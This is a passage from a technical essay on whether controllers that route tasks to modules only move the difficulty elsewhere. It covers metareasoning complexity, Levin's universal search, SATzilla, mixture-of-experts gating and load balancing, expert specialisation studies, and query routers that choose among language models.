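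To gain the remaining 6 points, the router has to predict which maths questions A will get wrong and B will get right, even though A is better at maths overall. A rough prediction is of little use. Suppose that, before A runs, a detector correctly classifies 80% of the questions A will get right and 80% of those it will get wrong. It will correctly flag 8% of maths questions and mistakenly flag another 18%. If the router sends all of these to B, the maths score falls from 90% to 87.6%, because A would have answered most of them correctly and B gets only 60% right. A detector with 90% accuracy raises the score to 91.8%, a gain of less than a third of the 6 points.

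The size of this last gap depends on how often the two models fail on the same questions. If B fails on every maths question that A fails on, and A fails on every law question that B fails on, the oracle router also scores 90% and the gap is zero. If the two models never fail on the same question, the oracle router scores 100%.

### How much information a choice contains

Choosing among eight modules supplies at most 3 bits of information, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of eight. A one-page letter contains a couple of thousand bits even after very good compression. So if a controller picks the module that writes the letter, nearly all of the letter's content must come from the module or the original message. The controller therefore doesn't seem to do the module's work.

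But the number of bits measures the length of an answer, not the effort of finding it. Whether a program will ever stop is a one-bit answer, yet no procedure can compute it for every program. Other one-bit answers are computable in principle but may take far too long.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a robot that can dig for gold at site A, silver at site B or copper at site C. Gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2, and not digging is worth 1 because it saves the cost of digging. The chance of finding gold is one in eight, and the chances of finding silver and copper are each one in two. The robot has five units of time for tests before it digs. Testing for silver takes three units and each of the other tests takes two, so it can't run all three. The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver,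 only gold could be better, so the robot should test for gold next. If there is no silver, it should test for copper.

With three sites, a person can work this out on paper. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that with many options, even deciding whether a particular test is a good one to start with is NP-hard. A fast general method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The result holds even if each option has at most one test with two possible outcomes. So a controller's choice can be hard to compute even when it is only one bit and each test is simple.

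NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases. As the computer scientist Leonid Levin explains in *Hardness of Search Problems*, these may be extremely rare, and researchers have found algorithms that are fast on average for many such problems. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, the theorem rules out a controller that is both fast and always right, but not a fast one that usually chooses well.

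The argument from bits also gets weaker as the controller does more. An orchestrator that chooses among eight modules at each of 20 steps supplies up to 60 bits through its choices, and the instructions it writes can be as long as the modules' answers.

### Trying every module

If a system can check answers, it can run every module instead of choosing one. Suppose eight programs use different methods to factor numbers, and nobody knows which is fastest for 8,633. The system runs one step of each program in turn until one produces 89 and 97, then multiplies these to confirm the answer. If the fastest successful program needs t steps, including the check, the system takes at most 8t steps. With K modules, the limit is K × t. If each module runs on its own computer, the user waits only as long as the fastest successful one takes, but the total computation can still reach K × t steps.

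A verifier is a procedure that checks a proposed answer without having to produce it. When a system has one, choosing the right module can save only a limited amount of computation. For example, a perfect controller supplies 3 bits of information when it picks one of eight factoring programs. A system without a controller can instead run all eight and check their answers, which takes at most 2³ = 8 times as much computation.

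Partial knowledge is useful too. The system can give more computing time to the modules that look more promising. If a module gets a share q of the time and needs t steps to succeed, the whole system takes about t/q steps. With equal shares among eight modules, the system takes about eight times as long as the right module would alone. If the controller gives half of the time to the right module, the system takes only about twice as long, and the controller can do this without strong evidence for that module.

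Levin took this idea to its limit in 1973. His universal search runs every possible program, using computation in place of judgement, so nobody has to supply modules or understand the problem. It applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A program l bits long gets about 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share. If some program of length l finds and checks a solution in t steps, universal search solves the problem in about 2ˡ × t steps.

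For a given program, the factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem gets, so universal search is as fast as the best possible method "up to a constant factor". Theorists often ignore constant factors, but this one is enormous in practice. A program of 100 bits is about as long as a dozen typed characters, and 2¹⁰⁰ is roughly 10³⁰. If such a program solves a problem in a millionth of a second, universal search could take about three million times the age of the universe.

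In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) argues that the constant need not be so large. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people prove difficult theorems, so he thinks they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. Every unnecessary bit in the language used to write the programs doubles the search time, so a good searcher needs a language in which useful programs are very short. Whether such a language exists is still an open question. In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) investigated whether the exponential dependence on program length in Levin's result and two related ones could be made polynomial.

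Trained models can shorten this search in practice. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) re-examines Levin's guarantee with language models in place of the universal computer that runs the programs. Training gives such a model a probability distribution over programs, so it can try likely solutions much earlier than a search ordered by length would. A program to which the model gives a probability of one in a thousand takes about a thousand times its own running time to find, even if it is hundreds of bits long. But the search is faster because the model has learned which solutions suit which problems, and this is the kind of ability that a controller needs according to the relocation objection.

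### When nobody can check the answers

Without a verifier, running both models on every question in the maths and law example uses twice the compute and leaves the score at 90%. If A and B disagree on a maths question and exactly one of them is right, A is six times as likely to be right, so the best policy is to accept A's answer every time. With a perfect verifier, the system gains all 6 of the remaining points, because it can accept B's answer whenever A's fails the check.

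Because of the same difficulty, running both modules doesn't help in the yes/no system. One outputs "yes" and the other "no", and the only way to check either output is to answer the question.

The answers to many useful tasks are hard to check. Suppose the purchasing office asks three models what penalty the supplier owes. Two answer 6% and one answers 5%. The system could take a vote, which requires no understanding of contracts, but voting works well only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Here two models missed the clause that caps the penalty, so the vote gives the wrong answer. To find the right one, the system has to read the contract properly, even after running all three models.

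Sometimes a computer can check one kind of answer but not its opposite. For example, if someone claims that a number has a factor between 1,000 and 2,000 and names it, one division is enough to check the claim, but it is not enough to check a claim that the number has no such factor.

The more candidates a system tries, the more likely an imperfect verifier is to accept a wrong one. Suppose the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers and its errors are independent. If the system would have to check 100 wrong answers before reaching a right one, there is a 63% chance that it accepts a wrong one first. Universal search would make this much worse because it tries short programs first, and a short program may produce an answer that passes a faulty check without solving the problem.

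### SATzilla

The best-known early success with features that are quick to compute is SATzilla, a system for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a logical formula with many true-or-false variables, and the task is to determine whether any combination of values makes the formula true. Checking a given combination is quick, but no known method quickly finds a working combination for every formula that has one.

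Researchers have written many programs that solve SAT problems, and no single one is fastest on every formula. The system described in *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) therefore chooses a solver for each formula. It first computes features of the formula, such as its size. For each solver, a statistical model fitted to that solver's earlier runs uses these features to predict how long the solver will take. The system then runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. A later version predicts each solver's performance score directly instead of its running time.

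SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. The organisers ran the competition independently of SATzilla's developers, so these results are stronger evidence than a test the developers designed. To choose a solver, SATzilla's selector only has to identify what kind of formula it has received and which solver has done well on that kind, without solving the formula itself.

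An even simpler controller may be enough. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) presents one that finds the k training formulas with features most similar to a new formula's, then selects a solver based on how the solvers did on them. The paper describes it as much simpler and more efficient than SATzilla.

These results show that choosing a method does not always require the ability to carry it out, but SAT is a favourable case. The controller can learn from a large set of formulas on which every solver has already run, but it may choose badly when a formula comes from an unfamiliar source. Mistakes are also fairly harmless, because a sound solver that is poorly suited to a formula usually wastes time rather than returning a wrong answer, so the system can stop it and try another. By contrast, if the purchasing office's router picks a poor model, the office may get a plausible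 letter with the wrong penalty.

Running all the solvers side by side would also work for SAT. If there are ten solvers and the fastest needs one second, a system with no controller needs about ten seconds of computation, while a single solver might need an hour. So part of the benefit comes from having a varied pool of solvers, and a good controller adds to it by avoiding the tenfold increase in computation.

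### The cost of deciding what to compute

A controller uses time and computation that the system could have spent on the task. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) analyses how to divide these resources between metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to reason, and carrying out a solution.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a rule in 1991 for deciding how long a system should compute before acting, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the final decision, assuming the system continues in the best way afterwards, minus a penalty for the computing used. The system should keep computing while some computation has a positive value, and then act.

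*Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Suppose a correct answer in the maths and law example is worth one dollar and the router already knows the type of each question. Perfect information about which model will succeed would raise the score from 90% to 96%, so it is worth 6 cents per query. If each further test of the question costs 1 cent, the router should run at most six tests per query on average, and a test that costs more than 6 cents is never worth running.

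Following the rule exactly can take a lot of computation. Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that deciding which computations to perform is often harder than solving the original problem. Conitzer and Sandholm illustrate this with a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities overnight. A planning program can improve the routes in each city, and the company knows exactly how much each hour of planning there will save. With five hours available, it can save 2.5 by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't build a good plan by extending a shorter one.

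Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing the time in this way is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. It becomes easy if every extra hour brings a smaller improvement than the one before. Improvements tend to shrink, but many programs don't meet this condition because they start with a set-up phase that brings no improvement.

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied an agent that has to decide at every step whether to act or keep planning. In one of their examples, a Mars rover can find a better route by planning longer, but an approaching sandstorm may damage it before it moves. They proved that finding the best balance is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself. However, their method may have to solve the planning problem completely to find out how much planning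 would have been worthwhile. The rover would also have to decide how long to spend on this decision, then how long to spend on deciding that, and so on. Like the homunculus regress, this one can end only with a step that takes no further deliberation. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, discusses the same regress as a problem for theories of rational choice that account for the limits of thinking.

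An approximation that takes little compute can end the regress. Russell and Wefald evaluated each computation as if it were the last one before the decision. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they used this approximation in a program for the board game Othello to choose which positions to examine next. The program clearly beat a standard search program that judged positions by the same formula, and it examined far fewer positions. Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption behind the approximation is false in general. Two computations may be useless separately but valuable together, and a program that looks only one computation ahead will perform neither. *Selecting Computations* shows that such a program may stop too early but never too late, because whenever it would perform another computation, the best policy would perform one too.

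Lin and colleagues used a similar approximation and found that it worked best on problems where balancing planning and acting well made a large difference. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that a moderate amount of metareasoning can work better than doing none or trying to do it optimally.

A fixed rule goes further and removes the deliberation from the running system. A chess program can look a set number of moves ahead, and a router can send every question that contains an equation to model A. Neither has to compute whether a different rule would suit the present case better, so the regress never begins. Russell and Subramanian recommend judging such designs by bounded optimality. Under this standard, the designer looks for the program that will do best overall in the situations it is likely to meet, given the computer it runs on, even if some of its decisions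 are not the best possible.

As the relocation objection predicts, the difficulty moves from the running system to its designer, who still has to find a good rule. That may be difficult, but one rule can serve many queries. Suppose it costs $10,000 to train the router that identifies a question's type with 95% accuracy, and the system uses it for ten million queries. The training then costs a tenth of a cent per query. If each correct answer is worth one dollar, the router's improvement over the best single model is worth 13.5 cents per query.

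A fixed rule for choosing a solver works only while new queries resemble those it was designed for, and a good rule is harder to find when there are more solvers. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) modelled the human mind as a set of thinking systems. They found that the best number of systems depends on how much the environment varies and how hard it is to choose the right one. Under a plausible range of conditions, the best design had two systems, a fast one that did not deliberate and a slower, more accurate one. More systems would have made the mind more flexible, but not by enough to justify the extra time and effort of choosing among them.

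## Mixture-of-experts layers inside one network

SATzilla chose among solvers that people had already written and tested. In a mixture-of-experts network, the experts and the gate both start with random weights and are trained together. This design looks like a clear counterexample to the objection that routing only moves the difficulty, because the gate is thousands of times smaller than the set of experts it chooses from.

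### One layer, step by step

A language model passes text through a stack of dozens of layers, keeping a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In each layer, an attention step brings information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones and adds a gate that chooses among them.

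The Chinese company DeepSeek gives exact formulas in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Let u be the token's vector when it reaches the experts. The gate holds one vector eᵢ of the same length for each expert i, and the layer goes through four steps:

1. It scores each expert: sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ). The dot product u · eᵢ is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the sigmoid function turns it into a value between 0 and 1.
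2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each selected score by the sum of the selected scores, which gives weights gᵢ that add up to 1.
4. It runs the selected experts and adds their weighted outputs to the token's vector: h = u + Σ gᵢ FFNᵢ(u).

DeepSeek-V3 also adds the output of a shared expert that processes every token. The table shows a layer without a shared expert, with four experts, k = 2 and a token whose vector is u = (2, 1). Vectors in real models have thousands of numbers.

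| Expert | Gate vector eᵢ | u · eᵢ | Score sᵢ | Weight gᵢ | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.55 | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | not computed |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.45 | (3, −1) |
| 4 | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | not computed |

The layer's result is (2, 1) + 0.55 × (1, 3) + 0.45 × (3, −1), or about (3.9, 2.2). This vector goes to the next layer, which has its own gate and experts. Experts 2 and 4 don't run for this token, so the layer does half the computation its size would suggest.

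### From competing experts to hundreds per layer

The idea is older than language models. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained a system of separate networks, each of which learned to handle some of the training cases. An expert that did better than the others on a case received more of the training signal from it, and the gate learned to give that expert more weight on similar cases. On a vowel discrimination task, the procedure divided the work into subtasks that very simple experts could solve. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton compared the design with a single network on vowel recognition and also reported that the mixture divided the task in interesting ways.

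In the 1991 design, the gate received the same raw input as the experts and had to interpret it independently. This was feasible because the inputs were vowel sounds, which a few numbers are enough to describe.

Noam Shazeer and his co-workers made the mixture of experts a layer inside a larger network in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Their layer had up to thousands of experts, all with the same architecture but separate parameters, and it ran only a handful of them for each example. When the number of experts was very large, they used two levels of gating. The first gate picked groups of experts, and a second gate inside each group picked among its experts.

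Open models have since moved towards more and smaller experts. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256, plus a shared one. V4-Pro, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), uses six of 384 plus a shared one, so only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active for each token.

### Why gates collapse and how developers prevent it

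Routing collapse starts with small random differences. At the start of training, all the experts are about equally bad, but the gate happens to score some slightly higher. These experts receive more tokens, so they train more and improve faster than the rest, and the gate learns to raise their scores further.

*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives equations for a simplified layer in which every expert contributes in proportion to its gate weight. If pᵢ is the weight of expert i, Eᵢ its output and y the correct output, training changes the expert at the rate

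dEᵢ/dt = −η pᵢ (Σⱼ pⱼEⱼ − y),

where η sets how fast the experts learn relative to the gate. The expression in brackets is the error of the whole layer, which is the same for every expert. An expert with a weight of 0.6 therefore learns six times as fast as one with a weight of 0.1. If the layer runs only the top k, an expert outside the selection learns nothing from that token.

A collapsed layer wastes most of its parameters, and the popular experts become bottlenecks. The standard remedy, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) sets out, is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

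L = n Σ fᵢPᵢ.

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the gate assigns to it. With four experts and an even load, L is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert receives every token with full probability, L is 4. Training can't adjust fᵢ directly because it is a count, but lowering Pᵢ reduces the penalty most for the experts with the largest fᵢ, so training lowers the gate's scores for the busiest experts.

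Giving the penalty too little weight leaves the load uneven, while giving it too much interferes with learning to predict text. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) proposes adjusting the selection directly, by giving each expert a bias bᵢ and selecting the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After each training step, a rule lowers the bias of every overloaded expert and raises the bias of every underloaded one.

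Suppose expert 1 in the table has been receiving too many tokens and expert 4 too few, so their biases have reached −0.2 and +0.3. The adjusted scores are 0.68 for expert 1, 0.73 for expert 3 and 0.80 for expert 4, and the layer now selects experts 3 and 4. The biases affect only the selection, and the weights still come from the original scores, which gives 0.59 for expert 3 and 0.41 for expert 4. DeepSeek-V3's biases moved by 0.001 per step for most of its training, so a shift of 0.3 would take at least 300 steps.

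In DeepSeek's comparison on a model with about 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalty with biases raised the score on a set of school maths problems from 70.7 to 74.5 and on a coding test from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.3 to 67.2. Both methods remain in use. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a JetBrains model that uses the penalty, with a weight of 0.001. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that keeps separate biases for text and image tokens, because the total load can be even while the load within each kind is uneven.

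With load balancing, the gate sometimes sends a token to a lower-scoring expert because a higher-scoring one has been heavily used, a reason unrelated to the token itself. This would work badly if the experts' abilities were fixed, but during training each expert learns to process the tokens it receives.

### How small the gate is, and why that proves little

DeepSeek-V3's published dimensions show how small a gate can be. The token's vector has 7,168 numbers and each layer has 256 routed experts, so the gate has 7,168 × 256 ≈ 1.84 million parameters. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The 256 routed experts and one shared expert have 11.3 billion parameters in total. The gate therefore has about 0.016% of the layer's parameters, or one in 6,000. In V4-Pro, which has more and larger experts, it has one in 9,000.

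Comparing the gate's parameters with those of all the experts slightly understates the gate's share of the computation, because each token passes through the whole gate but only a few of the experts. In each of these layers, DeepSeek-V3 runs nine experts per token, which together have about 396 million parameters, so the gate does roughly 0.5% of the layer's computation. It therefore seems too small to contain the ability of the experts it controls.

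However, the gate's input is u, a vector that the rest of the network has already computed from the text. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and the first three have no gate. By the time a token reaches the gate in layer 40, it has been through 39 complete layers and one more attention step. If the token is "penalty" in the purchasing office's contract, u may already indicate that the text is French law, that the word refers to money and that a number is likely to follow. The gate only has to compare this vector with 256 others. It is much like the telephone exchange, with the earlier layers as the caller.

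The gate's choices also contain more information than its size suggests. There are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to pick eight experts out of 256, so the choice in one layer can contain up to 48 bits, and the choices in all 58 gated layers up to about 2,800 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17 bits. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) cites work by Nuriyev and Kulp, who reconstructed the input tokens from the expert selections alone with 91.2% accuracy. A gate with under two million parameters can make such informative choices because the information is already in u.

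DeepSeek-V4 also reuses computation to classify whole prompts. Before answering, a chatbot often has to determine a prompt's subject or whether the prompt requires a web search. Developers usually run a separate small model for this, and that model has to process the entire prompt again. DeepSeek instead appends a special marker to the prompt, and the main model produces the classification from what it has already computed.

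A supporter of the relocation objection can therefore count the earlier layers as part of the controller, which makes the controller huge. But even without a gate, the network would have to compute most of u to predict the next token, and the gate adds little to that work.

The second reason to be cautious is that the gate and the experts train together. Each expert becomes good at whatever the gate sends it, so the gate doesn't have to learn how existing experts perform, as the selector must with the fixed algorithms in Rice's framework.

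This mutual adjustment can also go wrong. While training V4, DeepSeek found sudden jumps in the error tied to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the routing seemed to make these values worse. The jumps became rarer when DeepSeek loosened the link between gate and network by selecting experts with the network's parameters from some steps earlier, while running everything else with the current ones. It did this only during unstable periods, when training took about 20% longer as a result. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why the method works.

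### What the experts specialise in

In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Mistral found little sign that the experts in its model specialise by subject. It counted which experts the gates selected for documents from different parts of The Pile, a large collection of text. Physics and maths papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers all used the experts in very similar proportions at every layer. Only a set of generated maths exercises differed, and only marginally. However, neighbouring tokens often went to the same expert.

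One possible reason is that an expert's speciality may not match the way people sort documents. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats the test by dividing the share of an expert's tokens that come from each part of The Pile by that part's share of the whole collection. If each expert had one coherent subject, most of these ratios would be close to zero and a few would be very high. The paper argues instead that each expert covers a set of tiny, largely unrelated domains. Such an expert could be highly specialised and still look like a generalist in Mistral's counts.

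*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports that the gates in three mixture-of-experts models use a "standing committee" of experts whatever the domain. It sorts the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and records the routing weights in every mixture-of-experts layer. One model has shared experts that are always active by design, but a committee also forms in the two models without them.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labels individual experts and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that they have narrow roles, which change with depth. Early experts handle parts of words, middle ones syntax, deeper ones subject knowledge and late ones formatting. One expert in the model ERNIE handles words such as "and", "or" and "that". Another, in the open model OLMoE, handles patent and legal citations. This is about as close as the literature comes to the purchasing office's legal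 module, although citing a case is a much smaller task than reading a contract.

These findings are easier to reconcile at a finer scale. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks at single neurons inside the experts and identifies those it selects for only one domain. It then checks whether an expert rich in one domain's neurons also receives more of that domain's tokens. Some of the overlap between domains comes from tokens that occur in all of them. Even on those tokens, most of the difference between routes within a domain and routes across domains remains, so the mix of domains in each expert isn't random.

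The balancing rule affects how far experts can specialise by subject. If a penalty requires an even load within every document, a contract must use all the experts equally, so none can specialise in contracts. Balancing the load over a large batch of documents allows experts to specialise this way. DeepSeek found clearer specialisation by domain under its bias method, which balances over whole batches. In a test with small models of about one billion parameters, the prediction error was 2.258 with balancing per document and 2.253 with either method of balancing per batch. Letting experts specialise by subject therefore seems to help, but very little at that size.

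Researchers also disagree about how much the gate responds to context. *Semantic Parallelism* (2025) reports that in models including Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, a given token nearly always goes to the same few experts, so a table made in advance can predict its route from the token alone. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) traces 500 routes of the colon through the 48 layers of the same model. The colon takes different paths when it marks a type in Python code, introduces a list or separates hours from minutes. Any single layer shows little structure, and the pattern appears only over the whole path.

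Layer depth explains much of the disagreement. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* finds that token identity dominates routing in the layers nearest the input but not in the middle ones. This fits the fact that u contains little besides the token itself in early layers. DeepSeek used this in V4, replacing the learned gates in the first three layers with a fixed function of the token, although V4.1-Flash appears to have returned to learned gates in every layer.

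Routes in deeper layers can reflect a lot of context. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) examines the route of the token that ends a model's answer, using ten maths problems. Answers to the same problem had similar routes, and fewer than 5% of a route's nearest neighbours came from a different problem. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) finds that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, sends words that suggest doubt about the current approach, such as "wait" and "probably", mostly to a small set of experts.

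*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) gives the most useful general account of routing. The router's choices depend on the geometry of the network's internal vectors, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. Experts have to differ, or the layer would store many copies of the same network. But nothing in ordinary training makes their differences match categories people would recognise.

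### When nothing learns to choose

*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021), by Stephen Roller and colleagues, provides a stronger test of how much the choice of expert matters by removing the learning from it. Each token is assigned to an expert by a hash, a fixed rule that scatters the vocabulary over the experts. The gate has no parameters and doesn't use context. In models of up to 4.5 billion parameters, hashing was highly competitive with the best learned gates of the time. Roller and colleagues suggested that perhaps none of the existing methods routed particularly well, which agrees with the later finding by Yoon and colleagues that trained gates miss better routes on difficult tokens.

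More recent results are less favorable to fixed rules. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small language models of 76 to 84 million parameters with many kinds of routing and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learned gate | 32.76 |
| Best run with a smaller learned gate | 33.93 |
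| No experts, same computation per token | 34.49 |
| Frozen random gate | 35.03 |
| Fixed hash of the token's position | 36.04 |

Ternovtsii and Bilak emphasise that little is lost without learning, since even the hash is only about 10% worse than the best gate. But both fixed rules did worse than an ordinary network that had no experts and used the same computation per token. So in this experiment, all the benefit of having experts came from learning where to send the tokens. The experts were unusually small, with one neuron each, and each fixed rule was tested in only one training run, so larger models might behave differently.

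*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares a learned gate with a frozen random one on a toy problem in modular arithmetic, with five runs each. All five runs with the learned gate solved the problem, after a median of about 10,000 passes through the data. Four runs with the random gate solved it, after a median of about 27,500 passes, and in the fifth, accuracy stayed at chance.

Fixed routing rules work as well as they do because the experts adapt to them. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) discusses the explanation that experts can compensate for poor routing because they have far more parameters than the gate. In the paper's experiments on attention, where the parameter ratio was about 80 to 1, a learned gate reached a perplexity of 48.7, compared with 49.8 for a frozen random gate. In a DeepSeek-V3 layer, the ratio of expert to gate parameters is 6,000 to 1.

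The experts lose this advantage if the routing changes after training, because by then they have settled into their roles. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) tests several untrained routing rules on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI whose experts were trained alongside an ordinary gate. The average score was 36.1 with a hash, 45.0 with random choices, and 54.1 with a rule derived from the experts' own weights.

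This difference in timing is decisive for the relocation objection. Before training, no expert is the right one for a token, so a rule with no understanding of the token can serve as the controller. Its success is little evidence about controllers that have to match a task to an existing skill. Once training has made some experts better than others for each token, a controller without relevant information does badly.

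### Are they specialists under a controller?

The experts in these layers are not the kind of modules the objection is about, because none of them can complete a task alone. In DeepSeek-V3, a token passes through eight routed experts in each of 58 layers, or 464 of the model's 14,848 routed experts. Each expert outputs a vector that only later layers of the same network can use.

The layers are better understood as a way to run one large model with less computation. They neither support nor refute the objection, because the gate never does the job that is hard according to the objection. They do show that a selector can add almost no computation when it uses a representation the system needs anyway.

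### Experts that train separately

Some developers have built mixtures from experts that are specialists in the ordinary sense. For Branch-Train-MiX, published in 2024, researchers at Meta trained copies of one language model separately on subjects such as maths and code. They then used the copies' feed-forward networks as experts in a single model, averaged the remaining parameters, and trained the combined model further so that it could learn to route.

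*Self-MoE* (2024) built experts for knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The router sent coding questions mainly to the coding expert and knowledge questions mainly to the knowledge expert. For some questions, it also used an expert from another field, especially the reasoning expert.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) goes further and omits the joint training, so that organisations can contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains an expert on its own documents. The system then combines these experts with a general one and routes tokens using information about each expert's domain. Adding the independent experts to the general one gave an average relative improvement of 41%. The combined model was 10.1% better than earlier ways of merging models, and it also beat a standard mixture of experts trained with the same amount of computation and access to all the data.

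FlexOlmo is much better evidence than any ordinary mixture of experts against the objection that routing only moves the difficulty. Its experts had their skills before the router existed, and routing by domain was enough to benefit from them. Similarly, in the pool of a maths model and a law model, knowing a question's subject was enough to get most of the available gain. The comparison with a standard mixture also suggests that keeping the specialists separate need not reduce quality. But the experts' domains came from the owners' data collections, so people had already done much of the sorting. The router also still uses vectors computed by a shared network.

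DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for V4, in fields such as maths, coding and following instructions, and then trained one final model to imitate them all. During this training, the final model writes its own answers, and its predictions are moved towards those of the specialists. DeepSeek weights each specialist by importance. Users get a single model, so no separate controller has to choose among the specialists when a request arrives.

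## Routers that pick one model for each query

FlexOlmo's router could use the network's internal vectors. Most companies that use language models can't do this, because they rent finished models from several suppliers and see only the models' text output. They can combine these models by putting a query router in front of them.

A query router tests the relocation objection (that routing only moves the difficulty) more directly than a mixture of experts does. The models already had their abilities when the router was built, and they don't adapt to its choices, so the router has to match each task to an existing skill before any model has tried the task.

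### How a router chooses

The usual design starts with an encoder, a fairly small language model that turns the query into an embedding. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, divide the rest into a predictor and a selector. The predictor uses the embedding to estimate p̂ₘ, the probability that model m will answer this query correctly. The selector then picks the model with the highest utility:

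Uₘ = (1 − λ) p̂ₘ − λ cₘ

Here cₘ is the cost of calling model m, scaled so that the most expensive model in the pool costs 1. The operator sets λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the router ignores cost, and at λ = 1 it always picks the cheapest model.

Suppose the purchasing office asks what a supplier owes for a delay of 12 days, and its router has three models to choose from.

| Model | p̂ₘ | cₘ | Utility at λ = 0 | Utility at λ = 0.2 | Utility at λ = 0.7 |
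|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | 0.92 | 1.00 | **0.92** | 0.54 | −0.42 |
| Legal model | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.88 | **0.64** | 0.05 |
| Small general model | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.47 | **0.15** |

The same three estimates lead to three different choices. The selector's arithmetic is trivial, so all the skill lies in producing the estimates.

To score a router, researchers first run every model on every test query. Let Yᵢₘ be 1 if model m answers query i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let r(i) be the model that the router picks for query i. For N queries, the accuracies of the router and the oracle are:

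A_router = (1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢ,ᵣ₍ᵢ₎

A_oracle = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₘ Yᵢₘ

The term maxₘ Yᵢₘ is 1 if at least one model answered query i correctly. The oracle gap is the oracle's score minus the score of either the best single model, which shows how much routing could gain, or a particular router, which shows how much that router has missed.

### A router that only looks up similar queries

A nearest-neighbour router is among the simplest designs. It works as follows:

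1. The developer runs every model on a set of training queries and records which answers were right.
2. The encoder turns each training query into an embedding, which the router stores with the record.
3. When a new query arrives, the encoder embeds it too, and the router finds the k stored queries with the closest embeddings.
4. For each model, the router takes the share of those k queries that the model answered correctly as its estimate p̂ₘ.
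5. The selector subtracts the cost term and picks the model with the highest result.

With k = 5, the closest matches to the question about the late delivery might be three questions about contracts, one about an invoice and one about customs rules. If the large model got four of them right, the legal model five and the small model two, the estimates are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.4. The router contains no information about contract law beyond what the encoder uses to place similar questions near each other.

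In practice k can be much larger, and Lu and colleagues used 750 neighbours in one set-up. Averaging over that many queries gives a steady estimate of how well a model handles questions of the same general kind, but it can hardly reflect an unusual clause in one contract.

### Twenty-one routers with nearly the same score

Many routers have more elaborate designs. Some use a classifier trained to predict each model's success, some rank models by pairwise comparisons, as chess ratings do, and others learn embeddings for both the models and the queries. Developers usually claim that their new method beats earlier ones, but they often test on different data with different pools of models.

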